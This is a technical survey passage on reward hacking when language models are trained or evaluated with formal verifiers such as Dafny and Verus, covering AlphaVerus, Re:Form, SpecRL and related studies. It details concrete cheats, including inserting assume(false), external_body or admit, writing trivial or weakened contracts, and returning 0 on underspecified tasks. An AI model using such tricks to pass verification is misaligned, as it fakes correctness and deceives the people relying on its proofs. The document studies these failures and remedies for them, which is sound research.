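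Dafny also has an `expect` statement, which the verifier treats as an assumption and the compiler turns into a run-time check. A `Sort` that begins with `expect false;` would verify but halt on every input. If a programmer puts `expect` before an assertion of the same fact, the assertion passes trivially because the verifier has already assumed the fact.

The Verus attributes `external` and `external_body` carry different risks. According to Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*, verified code can't call an `external` function, so marking a function `external` usually adds no assumption. With `external_body`, Verus ignores the body but lets callers rely on the contract. Putting `#[verifier::external_body]` above a sorting function would therefore make Verus accept any body, without changing the contract or the code.

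Verus's guide to writing proofs with language models lists `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and axiom tags as common ways for models to cheat, and says cheating "happens a lot when the proof task is difficult". Its sample prompt forbids `assume` and `admit` and tells the model to run a separate cheat checker before finishing. Other systems, such as the one in *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026), block such statements by means the model doesn't control.

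### Placeholders and trusted facts

Removing these constructs from the languages would make verification much harder. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* calls `assume` the "evil twin" of `assert`, but also describes it as an everyday debugging tool. A programmer whose proof fails can assume a fact that might be missing and run the verifier again. If the proof now succeeds, that fact was missing, and the programmer changes `assume` to `assert` and proves it. Programmers also use assume statements as placeholders for parts they haven't written yet, but a finished proof should contain no assume statements.

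Assume statements are useful for the same reasons in the drafts of a model that runs the verifier many times before submitting. Banning them only from the submitted file, rather than at every step, lets the model keep using them to locate errors.

Other assumptions stay in the finished program because they can't be proved from its source code. GCC's *Pragma Assume* gives an example from Ada, a language for safety-critical software, in which code depends on a machine integer having at least 64 bits. The hardware and compiler determine whether it does. Verifying Rust code that calls the standard `swap` function also requires an assumption, that `swap` exchanges two values. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* shows how to state this as a contract that Verus accepts without proof. Verus ships with many such contracts for Rust's standard library, so ordinary Verus programs depend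 on some unproven statements even if the programmer added none.

Trusted contracts can be wrong without any intent to cheat. Dafny's manual declares an external method `Random(n)` that takes a natural number and promises to return a natural number below *n*. The manual notes that *n* should be positive, since no natural number is below 0. Without that precondition, a call to `Random(0)` introduces a contradiction, so everything after the call verifies. The manual also suggests wrapping the external method in one that checks the result with `expect`, which would catch a bad value when the program runs.

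Verus's warning about contracts for traits, Rust's shared interfaces, is even broader, because Verus assumes that every implementation of the trait obeys the contract, including ones nobody has written yet.

Assuming a statement is less troubling if a different tool proves it. Frama-C's *assume and assert* (2012) describes a platform for analysing C programs in which one plug-in can assume a property and another can prove it, so that the property works like an intermediate lemma. Unlike a verifier reward, Frama-C tracks the status of each property, and those that no plug-in proves remain assumptions of the whole verification.

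### Counting what remains

Some researchers treat the number of remaining assumptions as a measure of progress. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) verified Rust implementations of a doubly linked list, in which each element records the positions of its two neighbours. Proofs about such lists are difficult because changing one link affects statements about the entire list. The work involved no training.

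The first verification, written by hand, had nine assume statements and three unproven lemmas, even though its invariant covered little beyond valid indices. Claude was then asked to verify all eight list operations against an invariant with twelve parts, and that attempt had 75 assume statements at its peak. Explicit conditions against cycles, together with five new lemmas, removed 17. Naming intermediate facts so that the solver could use them later, and strengthening the contract for allocating an element, removed another 44. Direct proofs replaced three more. The last 11 all concerned the same unproven relation between an element's distance along the links and its position in the abstract sequence. With those 11 still in the file, Verus reported 45 verified items and no errors.

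Antoneac and colleagues then put what they had learned into a reusable set of instructions for coding agents, which includes advice to use temporary assume statements while debugging. Six runs gave these results:

| List implementation | Model | Assume statements | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array with indices | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 |
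| Array with indices | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 |
| Rust standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 |
| Slot map | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 |

The last two runs have as few assume statements as the two complete proofs, but they leave more unproven. In the standard-library run, the agent trusted every operation that touches a pointer without proving it correct, so the verification can't reveal a bug in the actual list code. The single axiom in the fourth row is also more serious than it looks, because it covers `link`, the function that builds the list by connecting neighbouring elements.

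Even a count of both columns does not measure how much each assumption covers. Putting `assume false` at the top of each of the eight operations would give a count of 8, better than the 11 that Claude reached after long sessions. The count was informative in this study because the researchers read the proofs and wanted the gaps closed. As a training reward, it would favour a few sweeping assumptions over many small ones.

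### AlphaVerus and its filters

AlphaVerus is an early and well-documented case of assumptions spreading through a system that learns from its own output. Aggarwal and colleagues released it as a preprint in December 2024 and presented it at ICML in 2025. It used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that is weak by 2026 standards, to translate Dafny programs into Verus. Fewer than ten public repositories contained Verus code at the time, so there was almost no training data.

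The system started from a file on Verus syntax and five example programs. In each round it sampled 256 translations of every Dafny program and sent those that verified to the filters. If none verified, it ran a tree search in which the model used the error messages to repair drafts with valid syntax. The search gave priority to drafts with a larger share of verified functions and fewer errors. Programs that passed the filters joined the pool of examples for the next round's prompts, and the model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

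Aggarwal and colleagues built three filters.

*Rules.* A text search rejected programs that contained `assume (false)`, the attribute `external` or a trivial precondition.

Llama compared each translation with its Dafny source and judged whether the specifications matched. The prompt allowed reasonable new limits on input size to prevent integer overflow. For a Fibonacci function, a limit of about 47 was acceptable, but a limit of 5 was not. The filter sampled 32 judgements and discarded the translation if enough were negative.

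In the exploit step, the model received only the translated specification and tried 32 times to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any attempt verified, the specification was too loose and the system discarded the translation. Successful exploits became examples for later attempts.

The final collection had 579 exploits and 247 translated programs, about 45% of the 562 the system attempted. With these examples in its prompt and the tree search to repair its drafts, Llama solved 32.9% of a set of verified programming tasks based on the HumanEval benchmark, up from 11.8% with a few ordinary examples.

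The filters let at least one clear error through. In one of the paper's example translations, the original Dafny function adds 1, 2, 3 and so on to a running total, but subtracts the next number instead whenever the total exceeds it. The Verus contract requires the result to be *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The two agree up to *n* = 3, but for *n* = 4 the original gives 2 and the formula gives 10. The new contract is precise but describes a different function, which the comparison filter should have caught.

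### The run without filters

To measure what the filters contributed, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them and ran the loop on 100 programs from DafnyBench. Apparently successful translations rose to a large fraction of the set, mainly because of `assume (false)`. The statement first appeared in one program, then spread through the examples until, by their account, the model used it in every program and the number of correct translations stopped growing.

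The loop's design helps explain the speed. With 256 samples per program, a trick that turns up in one sample out of 200 has a 72% chance of appearing at least once for a given program. According to the paper's appendix, each prompt contains a random half of the pool. Once one example of the trick enters the pool, it therefore appears in about half of the next round's prompts. With three examples in the pool, at least seven in eight prompts contain one or more of them. The trick also works on programs that the model can't translate honestly, so the pool has no honest examples of those programs to compete with it.

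After the statement was banned, the model wrote trivial specifications, left small gaps in translated ones and produced degenerate translations, although its prompt told it not to change the `requires` and `ensures` clauses. It also found rarer debugging statements, including one that permits infinite loops like the endless `Sort` in the previous section. Aggarwal and colleagues give examples of these later tricks but don't report how often they occurred.

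The experiment shows that reusing whatever the verifier accepts is enough to turn a rare cheat into the usual answer. Cheats would probably spread similarly in rejection fine-tuning, and this would be harder to undo. In AlphaVerus, deleting the bad examples from the pool removes their influence, but after fine-tuning the learned behavior would remain in the model's weights.

The result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning with GRPO, which also learns from failed attempts and does not put earlier answers in the prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues tested one model on 100 programs and removed all three filters at once, so the run can't show how much each one mattered. Ma and colleagues' episode with an infeasible contract is more direct evidence.

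There is less evidence for F*. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Chakraborty and colleagues on writing F* programs with language models, but their own system, AlphaVerus, uses Verus, and the reinforcement-learning experiments by Tan and by Ma and colleagues use Dafny. If the reward depended only on whether F* accepts a file, a model could earn it with `admit ()`, just as it could earn a Verus reward with `assume(false)`. This follows from how F* works, but none of these experiments tested it.

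## When the model writes the specification

A model that writes the specification doesn't need an assume statement, because it can leave out whatever it can't prove. Most of the training research on this case gives the model a finished program and asks it to write a contract and the proof annotations. The program is fixed and usually correct, so a false success is a contract that guarantees almost nothing about a correct program. This is still a problem, because other verified code can rely only on what the contract guarantees.

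### Every clause is one more thing to prove

Let *c* be the given code, P the precondition the model writes, and Q₁ to Qₙ its postcondition clauses. Apart from safety checks such as array bounds, the verifier has to show

$$P \;\Rightarrow\; wp(c, Q_1) \wedge wp(c, Q_2) \wedge \dots \wedge wp(c, Q_n).$$

Deleting a clause removes one term from the right-hand side without making the others harder to prove. Strengthening P makes the whole formula easier to prove, because the proof has to cover fewer inputs.

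Suppose each clause has a 90% chance of being both true of the code and provable with the annotations supplied, independently of the others. A contract with five clauses then passes 59% of the time, and one with two clauses passes 81% of the time. The contract `ensures true` passes whenever the code is free of errors such as out-of-range indices. If the reward depends only on the verdict, all three earn the same score when they pass. Under GRPO, the shorter contracts would score above their group's average more often, and nothing in the reward would favor the longer ones.

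In programs with several methods, a weak contract can make a caller's proof fail, which gives some protection. But the model also writes the callers' contracts, and it can drop any clause that needs the missing guarantee.

### What happened when only the verdict counted

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) tested this in Dafny with Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 models at five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a program without its specification and returned the whole program with a contract and annotations added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, mostly for programs translated from Python, and Dafny verified them. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples to teach it Dafny's syntax, then used another 4,500 for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The models wrote no reasoning before their answers.

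The three training runs at each size differed in their rewards:

- The first rewarded a file for compiling and for verifying.
- The second added a "subset reward" for a specification at least as strong as the reference.
- The third kept the subset reward and added two standard regularisers, a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model and a bonus for varied output.

The table shows what percentage of each model's outputs on held-out programs verified, and what percentage had a specification at least as strong as the reference.

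| Model size | Fine-tuning only | Verification reward | Subset reward | Subset reward, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 | 60.9 / 28.5 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 | 59.0 / 31.8 |
| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 | 73.4 / 42.0 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 | 74.0 / 44.1 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 | 84.0 / 53.9 |

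Under the verification reward, the smallest model had the highest pass rate, slightly above that of a model 28 times its size. It also had the lowest share of strong specifications of any model trained by reinforcement learning. In the 3B model, the pass rate rose by 37 percentage points and the share of strong specifications by only 4. Assuming every specification counted as strong also verified, the strong share of accepted specifications fell from 55% to 36%. The subset reward raised it to 60%.

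Yan and colleagues report that the share of strong specifications kept falling as training on the verification reward continued, but their final figures are a little above those of the fine-tuned models. The share may have risen early in training and then declined, which would explain both results. Either way, the specifications became weaker relative to how often they passed. At every model size, the subset reward produced far more strong specifications but somewhat fewer passes.

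Some of the weak specifications omitted clauses the model couldn't prove. Others contained statements that are true of any program, such as `ensures "abc" == "abc"` and `ensures |rpn| >= 0 ==> true`. Such padding doesn't increase the verification reward, so it is probably left over from fine-tuning, where methods usually come with several `ensures` lines. Counting clauses would therefore be a poor test for weakness.

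In another example, a program searches a square grid for the letter `p` and returns its position. For grids that contain the letter, the reference guarantees that the returned position is inside the grid and holds a `p`. The specification written by the model trained on the verification reward guarantees only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the grid's width. A program that always returned (0, 0) would satisfy it.

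### Two implication checks, and `ensures false`

For the subset reward, Dafny compares the model's contract (P′, Q′) with the reference (P, Q) by trying to prove two implications:

$$P \Rightarrow P' \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \Rightarrow (Q' \Rightarrow Q).$$

These are the two conditions of the strength ordering defined earlier, and they rule out the most obvious weak contracts. With `requires false`, P′ is false, so the first implication fails unless the reference also accepts no inputs. With `ensures true`, the second implication fails unless the reference's postcondition is also always true.

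The contract `ensures false` with no precondition is at the top of the ordering, so it passes both, and only the verifier rejects it. The subset reward therefore depends on verification, which is reliable only if the file contains no escape hatches such as `assume`.

Yan and colleagues also trained a variant without the verification reward, which is close to a direct test of this weakness. It verified somewhat less often than the main model but still more often than the fine-tuned one, so it clearly did not come to rely on `ensures false`. One possible reason is that they inserted the comparison into the program before running Dafny, so the comparison may itself have required the program to verify. Another is that the model had imitated ordinary contracts during fine-tuning, so it rarely or never wrote `ensures false` and had no chance to learn that doing so earned reward.

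The variant did score higher on a measure of novelty. For more than 17% of programs, at least one of its 128 attempts contained a postcondition that didn't follow from all the fine-tuned model's attempts combined, compared with about 8% for the main model. But unless the program also had to verify, a postcondition that is false of the program would count as new, so some of the extra novelty may be error.

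The comparison with the reference also has problems. In the grid example, the model trained with the subset reward wrote a contract that also covered grids without a princess. The contract guaranteed that a result of (−1, −1) means there is no `p`, and that a result with neither coordinate equal to −1 is a position that holds a `p`. As printed, this contract is not strictly stronger than the reference, although Yan and colleagues present it that way. It allows a result such as (−1, 5), which the reference rules out, because neither clause applies when only one coordinate is −1. Either the printed version omits a clause or the check missed the gap.

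To find out why specifications still failed, Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a 3B model trained with the subset reward. They classed 60 as weak specifications, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. Three of the trivial ones contained `ensures true`. They conclude that the main difficulty is writing strong, provable specifications, and that trivial cheating is rare.

That conclusion applies to a model whose reward already penalised triviality. Because the sample came from a different run, it doesn't show how common trivial specifications were under the verification reward alone. The group labelled "weak" also includes comparisons that failed to parse, and a parsing failure doesn't establish that a specification was weak.

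One of their examples of weakness is debatable too. The program processes weather data, and the reference requires every reading to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius, but it applies this limit to humidity and pressure as well. The model's precondition requires humidity and pressure to be at least zero, which is more sensible, and sets no limit on temperature. The check rejected this precondition because it excludes a humidity of −5, which the reference allows.

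### Pairs the program can never produce

In *SpecRL*, Huang and colleagues replace the reference with the program's own behaviour. A language model proposes inputs, and running the program on them gives the true outputs. A language model then proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs, chosen to resemble what a loose contract might permit. Because the programs are deterministic, these wrong pairs can never occur, so an accurate contract should reject them all.

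Recall `Max`, which returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. On [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 5. The researchers pair that input with 14 (the sum), 100 (an arbitrary large number) and 3 (an element that isn't the largest), and pair the empty array with 99. Consider two contracts, both of which verify:

- The first requires a non-empty array and guarantees a result at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4.
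- The second has no precondition and also guarantees that the result for a non-empty array is one of its elements. It rejects everything except the 99, so it scores 3/4.

To compute the score, the system turns the contract into an executable check that returns true when the precondition implies the postcondition. By default it asks for five inputs per program and three wrong outputs for each input, then removes duplicates and tests that don't run. If a program's original contract rejects most of these input-output pairs, a language model looks for weaknesses the tests may have missed, and the system generates more tests. The 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in total.

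The training reward adds up in stages:

$$r = 0.05\,[\text{extracted}] + 0.15\,[\text{compiles}] + 0.30\,[\text{verifies}] + 0.50 \times (\text{share of impossible pairs rejected}).$$

Each stage counts only if the attempt passed the previous ones. A verified contract that rejects six of ten pairs earns 0.80. Without further rules, a verified `requires false` would earn 0.50 even though it rejects no pairs, while a serious contract that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to vacuous contracts, and also to any file that contains an assume statement or alters the code.

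They trained Qwen-2.5 models at four sizes, starting from the fine-tuned models that Yan and colleagues had released. For comparison, they trained a second set with a reward based on the reference specification, in the style of *Re:Form*. The test set had 232 Dafny programs, averaging 227 lines and almost six methods each. The next table gives percentages for a single attempt. Cells with three numbers show results for the fine-tuned model, the reference-based reward and SpecRL, in that order.

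| Model size | Verified, SpecRL | Impossible pairs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.61 | 16.73 / 16.96 / 18.99 | 0.00 / 0.16 / 0.22 |
| 1.5B | 4.42 | 17.80 / 19.51 / 22.24 | 0.11 / 0.43 / 0.59 |
| 3B | 8.03 | 17.14 / 17.82 / 22.69 | 2.32 / 2.59 / 3.45 |
| 7B | 10.40 | 18.15 / 17.58 / 24.30 | 2.93 / 3.02 / 5.87 |

SpecRL does better in every row, even on the comparison with the reference, which was the other method's training target. The 7B model's programs also verified nearly twice as often as those of its fine-tuned starting point. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the programs having many methods, since callers are easier to verify when the contracts they depend on are accurate. Even so, nine out of ten attempts by the best model failed to verify.

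The average share of rejected pairs, in the middle column, is higher than the share of attempts that verified, which would be impossible if only verified contracts counted. So contracts that Dafny rejected also receive credit, and some of them may be wrong about the program.

A contract can reject impossible pairs by rejecting possible ones as well. The extreme case is again `ensures false`, which rejects every pair. When the researchers removed the verification stage from the 1.5B model's reward, the share of rejected pairs rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, the highest of any version they tried at that size, but the verification rate fell below that of the fine-tuned model. Removing the tests and keeping verification weakened the contracts, lowering the share of rejected pairs to 19.11%.

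The graded score works better than a yes-or-no comparison when the reference is weak. For example, the method `findItem` reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference contract guarantees that a reported item exists, but allows the method to answer "not found" when the item is there, so the contract rejects only two of eight impossible pairs. The model trained with the reference-based reward added a guarantee that covers only the first position in the list. Its contract rejected five of the eight pairs, which was enough to beat the reference and earn full reward. The SpecRL model kept gaining reward until its contract required the answer to be "found" exactly when a match exists anywhere in the list, which rejects all eight pairs.

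A finite set of tests can miss weaknesses too. Suppose a contract for `Max` requires a negative result for an empty array and, for any other array, a result that is one of its elements and at least as large as the *last* element. The program satisfies this contract, and the contract rejects all four impossible pairs above, so it would earn the full reward. Yet it allows 5 as the answer for [9, 5]. The model never sees the tests, so it can't aim at them directly, but training reuses the same tests for 20 passes over the data, which gives the model many chances to find contracts that happen to satisfy them.

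The method also needs contracts that can run. Some Dafny contracts use unbounded quantifiers or ghost functions, which exist only for the verifier. Requiring an executable test removed 17% of the training programs remaining at that stage. Proving each rejection with Dafny would handle such contracts, but in a trial on ten programs it took eight times as long.

### One model sets exercises for another

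In the systems above, the model is rewarded for its own specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the work in Verus between a proposer, which writes specifications, and a solver, which writes programs and proofs to meet them. The solver is built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It attempts each specification ten times, then trains by rejection fine-tuning on the attempts that verify, using at most one per specification.

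The fraction of attempts that pass also determines a specification's difficulty label. A specification is easy if at least 80% pass, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard if some but fewer than 20% pass, and "impossible" if none pass. The proposer's prompt contains twelve labelled examples, three from each class, and a request for a new specification of a given difficulty. The proposer learns only from these examples, and no reward updates its weights.

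Starting from 274 specifications that AlphaVerus had translated from Dafny, the solver reached 25.3% on a verified version of MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and 16.2% on one of HumanEval. Repeated fine-tuning on the original specifications alone gave 11.0% on each. A second setting started from each benchmark's own specifications, without their solutions. There, the solver reached 65.6% on the Dafny translations (compared with 34.5% for fine-tuning without new specifications), 36.8% on MBPP (compared with 3.8%) and 19.1% on HumanEval (compared with 5.6%). Raising the number of proposed specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased the score on the Dafny translations from 59.5% to 74.3%.

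A filter checks each proposed specification before it reaches the solver. The filter attaches the specification to a dummy function marked `external_body`, whose body consists of `assume(false)` and an arbitrary value, and runs Verus. Using `external_body` and `assume(false)` is legitimate here because there is no implementation yet and the filter only checks whether Verus can process the specification. On average, 47.7% of the distinct proposals passed. Without the filter, generating solutions took roughly twice as much compute and results did not improve.

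Wilf and colleagues describe the filter as a check on logical consistency as well as syntax. But Verus doesn't check a trusted contract for contradictions. A specification with `ensures false`, `requires false`, or `ensures true` would pass. The filter also can't determine whether a specification is useful or resembles what a programmer would want.

This matters much less than it would in *Re:Form*. If the proposer writes `ensures result >= 0`, returning 0 is a correct answer. The contract is not meant to describe another program, so it cannot misrepresent one. The system labels the specification easy, and the solver learns little from it. The system labels an infeasible specification "impossible" and takes no training examples from it. The final evaluation uses benchmark specifications from outside the loop, so a proposer that wrote only trivial exercises would make the solver's results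 worse.

The separation works because the proposer isn't rewarded when the solver succeeds. Rewarding it for solved specifications would create the same incentive to write weak ones that Yan and colleagues created by training models on the verdict. Even without that incentive, the proposer has limited control over difficulty. Specifications meant to be easy had an average pass rate of 55%, compared with 36% for those meant to be hard.

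Wilf and colleagues call the verifier's signal "non-exploitable". That is reasonable for the specification, which the solver doesn't choose, but it doesn't follow for the proof, because Verus would also accept a program containing `assume(false)`. This trick would also inflate the benchmark scores, since the same verifier computes them. Even with 32,000 proposed specifications per round, the solver reached only 26.3% on HumanEval, which suggests that the trick didn't spread. Because it works on every task, it would have pushed the scores close to 100%.

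### How often untrained models write weak contracts

Two 2026 studies measured the specifications that existing models write when prompted, without training on a verifier reward. The results give some idea of how weak these specifications are before training weakens them further.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) used VeriFast, a verifier suited to C programs that manipulate memory directly. They gave 303 functions, each in three versions, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. One version described the intended behaviour in words, and the other two included formal contracts at different levels of detail. The models had to add whatever VeriFast needed and could change the contracts. At least two researchers then compared each contract with the original.

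Of the 2,727 resulting contracts, 87% were equivalent to the original, 5% were stronger, 4% were weaker, and the rest had changed in some other way. Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from descriptions in words, where about one in eight contracts was weakened. When given a formal contract, the models weakened only 2 of 1,818, even though most of their files failed to verify. Prompted models therefore seem to have little tendency to weaken a contract they are given. However, each output came from a single prompt, so the models were never shown a failed verification that might have led them to weaken the contract. The count for descriptions in words is also uncertain because agreement between the researchers was only fair (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect), largely due to ambiguity in the descriptions.

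In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) evaluate specifications by running them instead of relying on human judgement. Their 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming competition site. An AI agent reads a problem statement and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, without a program to work from. The researchers test these conditions on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and incorrect outputs. Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs. A specification succeeds only if it classifies every test correctly.

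| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The drop from the first column to the second is the share of specifications that looked right until the researchers tested what they should exclude. It is largest for GPT-5.3 Codex, at 19 percentage points. Few of that model's errors come from misunderstanding the problem. It wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems with a unique answer, but solved 153 of them when asked for an ordinary Python program.

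The drop isn't a pure measure of weakness, though. A precondition that accepts invalid inputs fails these tests, but under the strength ordering it makes the contract *stronger*, because a program has to handle more cases. The weak contracts are those that accept wrong outputs or refuse valid inputs. On average, GPT-5.3 Codex's postconditions rejected 77% of the wrong outputs and its preconditions accepted 91% of the valid inputs, so loose postconditions appear to be the bigger problem. (Terms differ between papers as well. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification that accepts too much "unsound", while Huang and colleagues call it "incomplete".)

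The study also tests an easier remedy, asking a language model whether a specification is right. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. A training signal based on such a judge would reward about a quarter of these faulty specifications, and training would then favour the faults the judge misses.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
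|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference (*Re:Form*) | A good specification for every training program | A weak reference limits what the model learns, and an odd one penalises sensible contracts |
| Impossible input-output pairs (*SpecRL*) | A deterministic program and a contract that can both run | The tests miss some gaps, and a bug in the program counts as correct behaviour |
| A separate author (*Propose, Solve, Verify*) | A proposer that gains nothing from easy specifications, and outside specifications for evaluation | Specifications may be trivial or pointless |

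The first two remedies work only in combination with the verifier, because alone they reward contracts that are too strong, while verification alone rewards contracts that are too weak. AlphaVerus's exploit model tries to satisfy a contract with a trivial program. It needs neither a reference nor a correct program, but it catches only contracts that a trivial program can satisfy.

Using a separate model to write specifications solves a different problem from the other two approaches. It produces practice material for a model that writes code, and the specifications have no further use. It doesn't help a programmer who wants an accurate contract for an existing program. SpecRL is easier to apply for that purpose than the remaining approach, because it needs a program that can run rather than a trustworthy specification, which few programs have.

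None of the three covers the case in which a user describes a new program in words and a model writes both the contract and the code. There is no reference, and the only program available is the model's own, which may contain the mistake the contract was supposed to catch. The Codeforces tests come closest to covering this case, because people wrote them with the original problem in mind. Agarwal and colleagues use them only for evaluation, but they could also serve as a reward. They exist because contestants had a reason to break each other's programs, and most software has no comparable supply of tests.

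## When the given specification is already too weak

A task is underspecified if its contract accepts programs that the author didn't intend. On such a task, a model can earn the reward with a useless program without weakening the contract or adding assume statements.

Tan encountered this problem while training a model on Dafny tasks and calls it specification hacking. The term also covers specification leakage, in which the contract may be exact but comes with a function that already computes the answer.

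### A reward that rose from 0.022 to 0.581

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 tasks with a variant of GRPO and held out another 265 tasks for validation. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of Python programming problems that a language model had translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained a description of the problem in words, a contract, any helper functions the contract used, and a method with an empty body. The model wrote eight solutions per task.

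A solution received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Solutions that altered a `requires` or `ensures` clause or contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}` also received 0.

The mean validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. By the final step, step 500, the training reward had reached 0.752 but the validation reward had fallen to 0.539, which Tan interprets as overfitting.

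These averages can overstate the share of solutions that verified, because a solution that compiles but doesn't verify still earns 0.1. If a share *v* verified and all the others compiled, the average would be *v* + 0.1(1 − *v*), so the peak average of 0.581 would mean *v* = 0.534. If none of the others compiled, *v* would be 0.581. Between 53% and 58% of solutions therefore verified at the peak, compared with at most 2% before training.

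That is suspiciously good for a model of this size. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tan, published the Dafny versions of the APPS problems in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). Vericoding is their word for writing verified code from a formal specification. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger general model, five attempts at each APPS task, and it solved 36.9%. The two sets of tasks are not identical, so the comparison is rough.

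### Returning zero and calling the helper

To find out where the reward came from, Tan read the solutions logged for five validation tasks. One task was about packing cowbells. Its only postcondition was that the result is not negative, and this body verified:

```
ensures result >= 0      // nothing else constrains the result
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Another was the farm-area task mentioned earlier, whose contract refers to a function containing the formula *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1. The model called the function:

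```
ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)   // the formula is in here
ensures result >= 0
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

A test of contract strength would flag the cowbell task as weak, since its contract allows any non-negative number, but would pass the farm task, whose contract allows exactly one result for each pair of inputs.

Five tasks out of 265 show that both faults exist and that the model benefited from them, but not how much of the 0.581 came from such tasks. Tan presents the reading as a diagnosis of mechanisms, not a count. In the logs, solutions also became short early in training and then barely changed between checkpoints. The model may have settled on a few tricks, but the same pattern would appear if it had learned short, correct solutions.

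The held-out tasks didn't reveal the problem because they came from the same source as the training tasks. Holding out tasks guards against memorised answers, but it doesn't help when both sets contain contracts that accept 0.

GRPO also learns from exploitable tasks sooner than from sound ones, because it needs groups that mix successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, Tan notes, a group of *K* attempts is mixed with probability

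$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

Suppose the untrained model satisfies a weak contract in 30% of attempts and solves a properly specified task in 1%. In groups of eight attempts, the weak task would yield both successes and failures 94% of the time, compared with 8% for the properly specified task. Early in training, the model would learn mostly from the weak tasks.

### Cheating or bad data

The argument for calling this cheating is that Tan's prompts described each problem in words, so the model had enough information to see that 0 was not the answer. A programmer who read the cowbell problem and delivered `result := 0` could hardly defend it by pointing to the contract. Training made such answers more common, which means it rewarded the model for ignoring the description whenever the contract allowed it.

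The argument for blaming the data is that the model did what the reward measured. Tan agrees, writing that the reward "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given". The thesis measures cheating by the hack rate, which includes only verified solutions that changed the contract or used a forbidden construct, so both examples count as honest successes. Bursuc and colleagues go further. They say that models were "correctly giving trivial solutions when the specs were weak" and describe the faulty specifications as valid tasks that differ from the intended ones.

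Much of the disagreement depends on what the model was told. In the main experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, the models received the formal specification without a description, so returning 0 was a correct answer to the task they were given. In Tan's run, returning 0 was wrong, but the reward scored it as correct. The problem still originates in the data, and neither view requires the model to have noticed that the specification was too weak. GRPO would reinforce `result := 0` even if the model had first written it as a placeholder.

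A model trained to satisfy the contract with as little work as possible may learn to do the same on tasks where a user's contract has an accidental gap. This is an open question, because Tan measured reward on tasks of the same kind as the training tasks.

### When a specification contains its own algorithm

Calling a supplied function is often good programming. In the farm task, the formula, which simplifies to (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1), is the entire problem, so typing it into the method body would show no more skill than calling the function that contains it. The task teaches a model very little, but the program is correct as long as the formula is.

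Ordinary tests can distinguish the two examples. A program that always returns 0 fails the first test whose answer isn't 0, while the farm program passes every test. The APPS problems come with tests, so a training run could require verified programs to pass them too. *AxDafny* (2026) does something similar in its evaluation, which treats the given specification as trusted but also compiles verified Dafny programs to Python and runs them on programming contest tests under time limits.

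The time limits matter for a different kind of helper. The usual definition of the Fibonacci numbers calls itself twice, so running it directly takes exponential time, while a simple loop needs about *n* steps. `ensures r == fib(n)` is probably the clearest contract for the loop, and the point of the task is to prove that the fast program agrees with the slow definition. But the contract doesn't limit running time, so `r := fib(n)` also satisfies it, and here the call is a real shortcut because it avoids both the loop and the proof.

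In Dafny and Verus, marking `fib` as a ghost function prevents executable code from calling it. Bursuc and colleagues use this in a task on adding binary numbers. A ghost function converts a string of bits to an integer, and the contract requires the result, once converted, to equal the sum of the converted inputs. This specifies the answer without showing how to add bit by bit. They call ghost functions only a partial remedy, since a model can often copy a ghost function's body into an ordinary function. They also expect any specification to reveal some of the implementation, and put the responsibility for this on the people who write the specifications.

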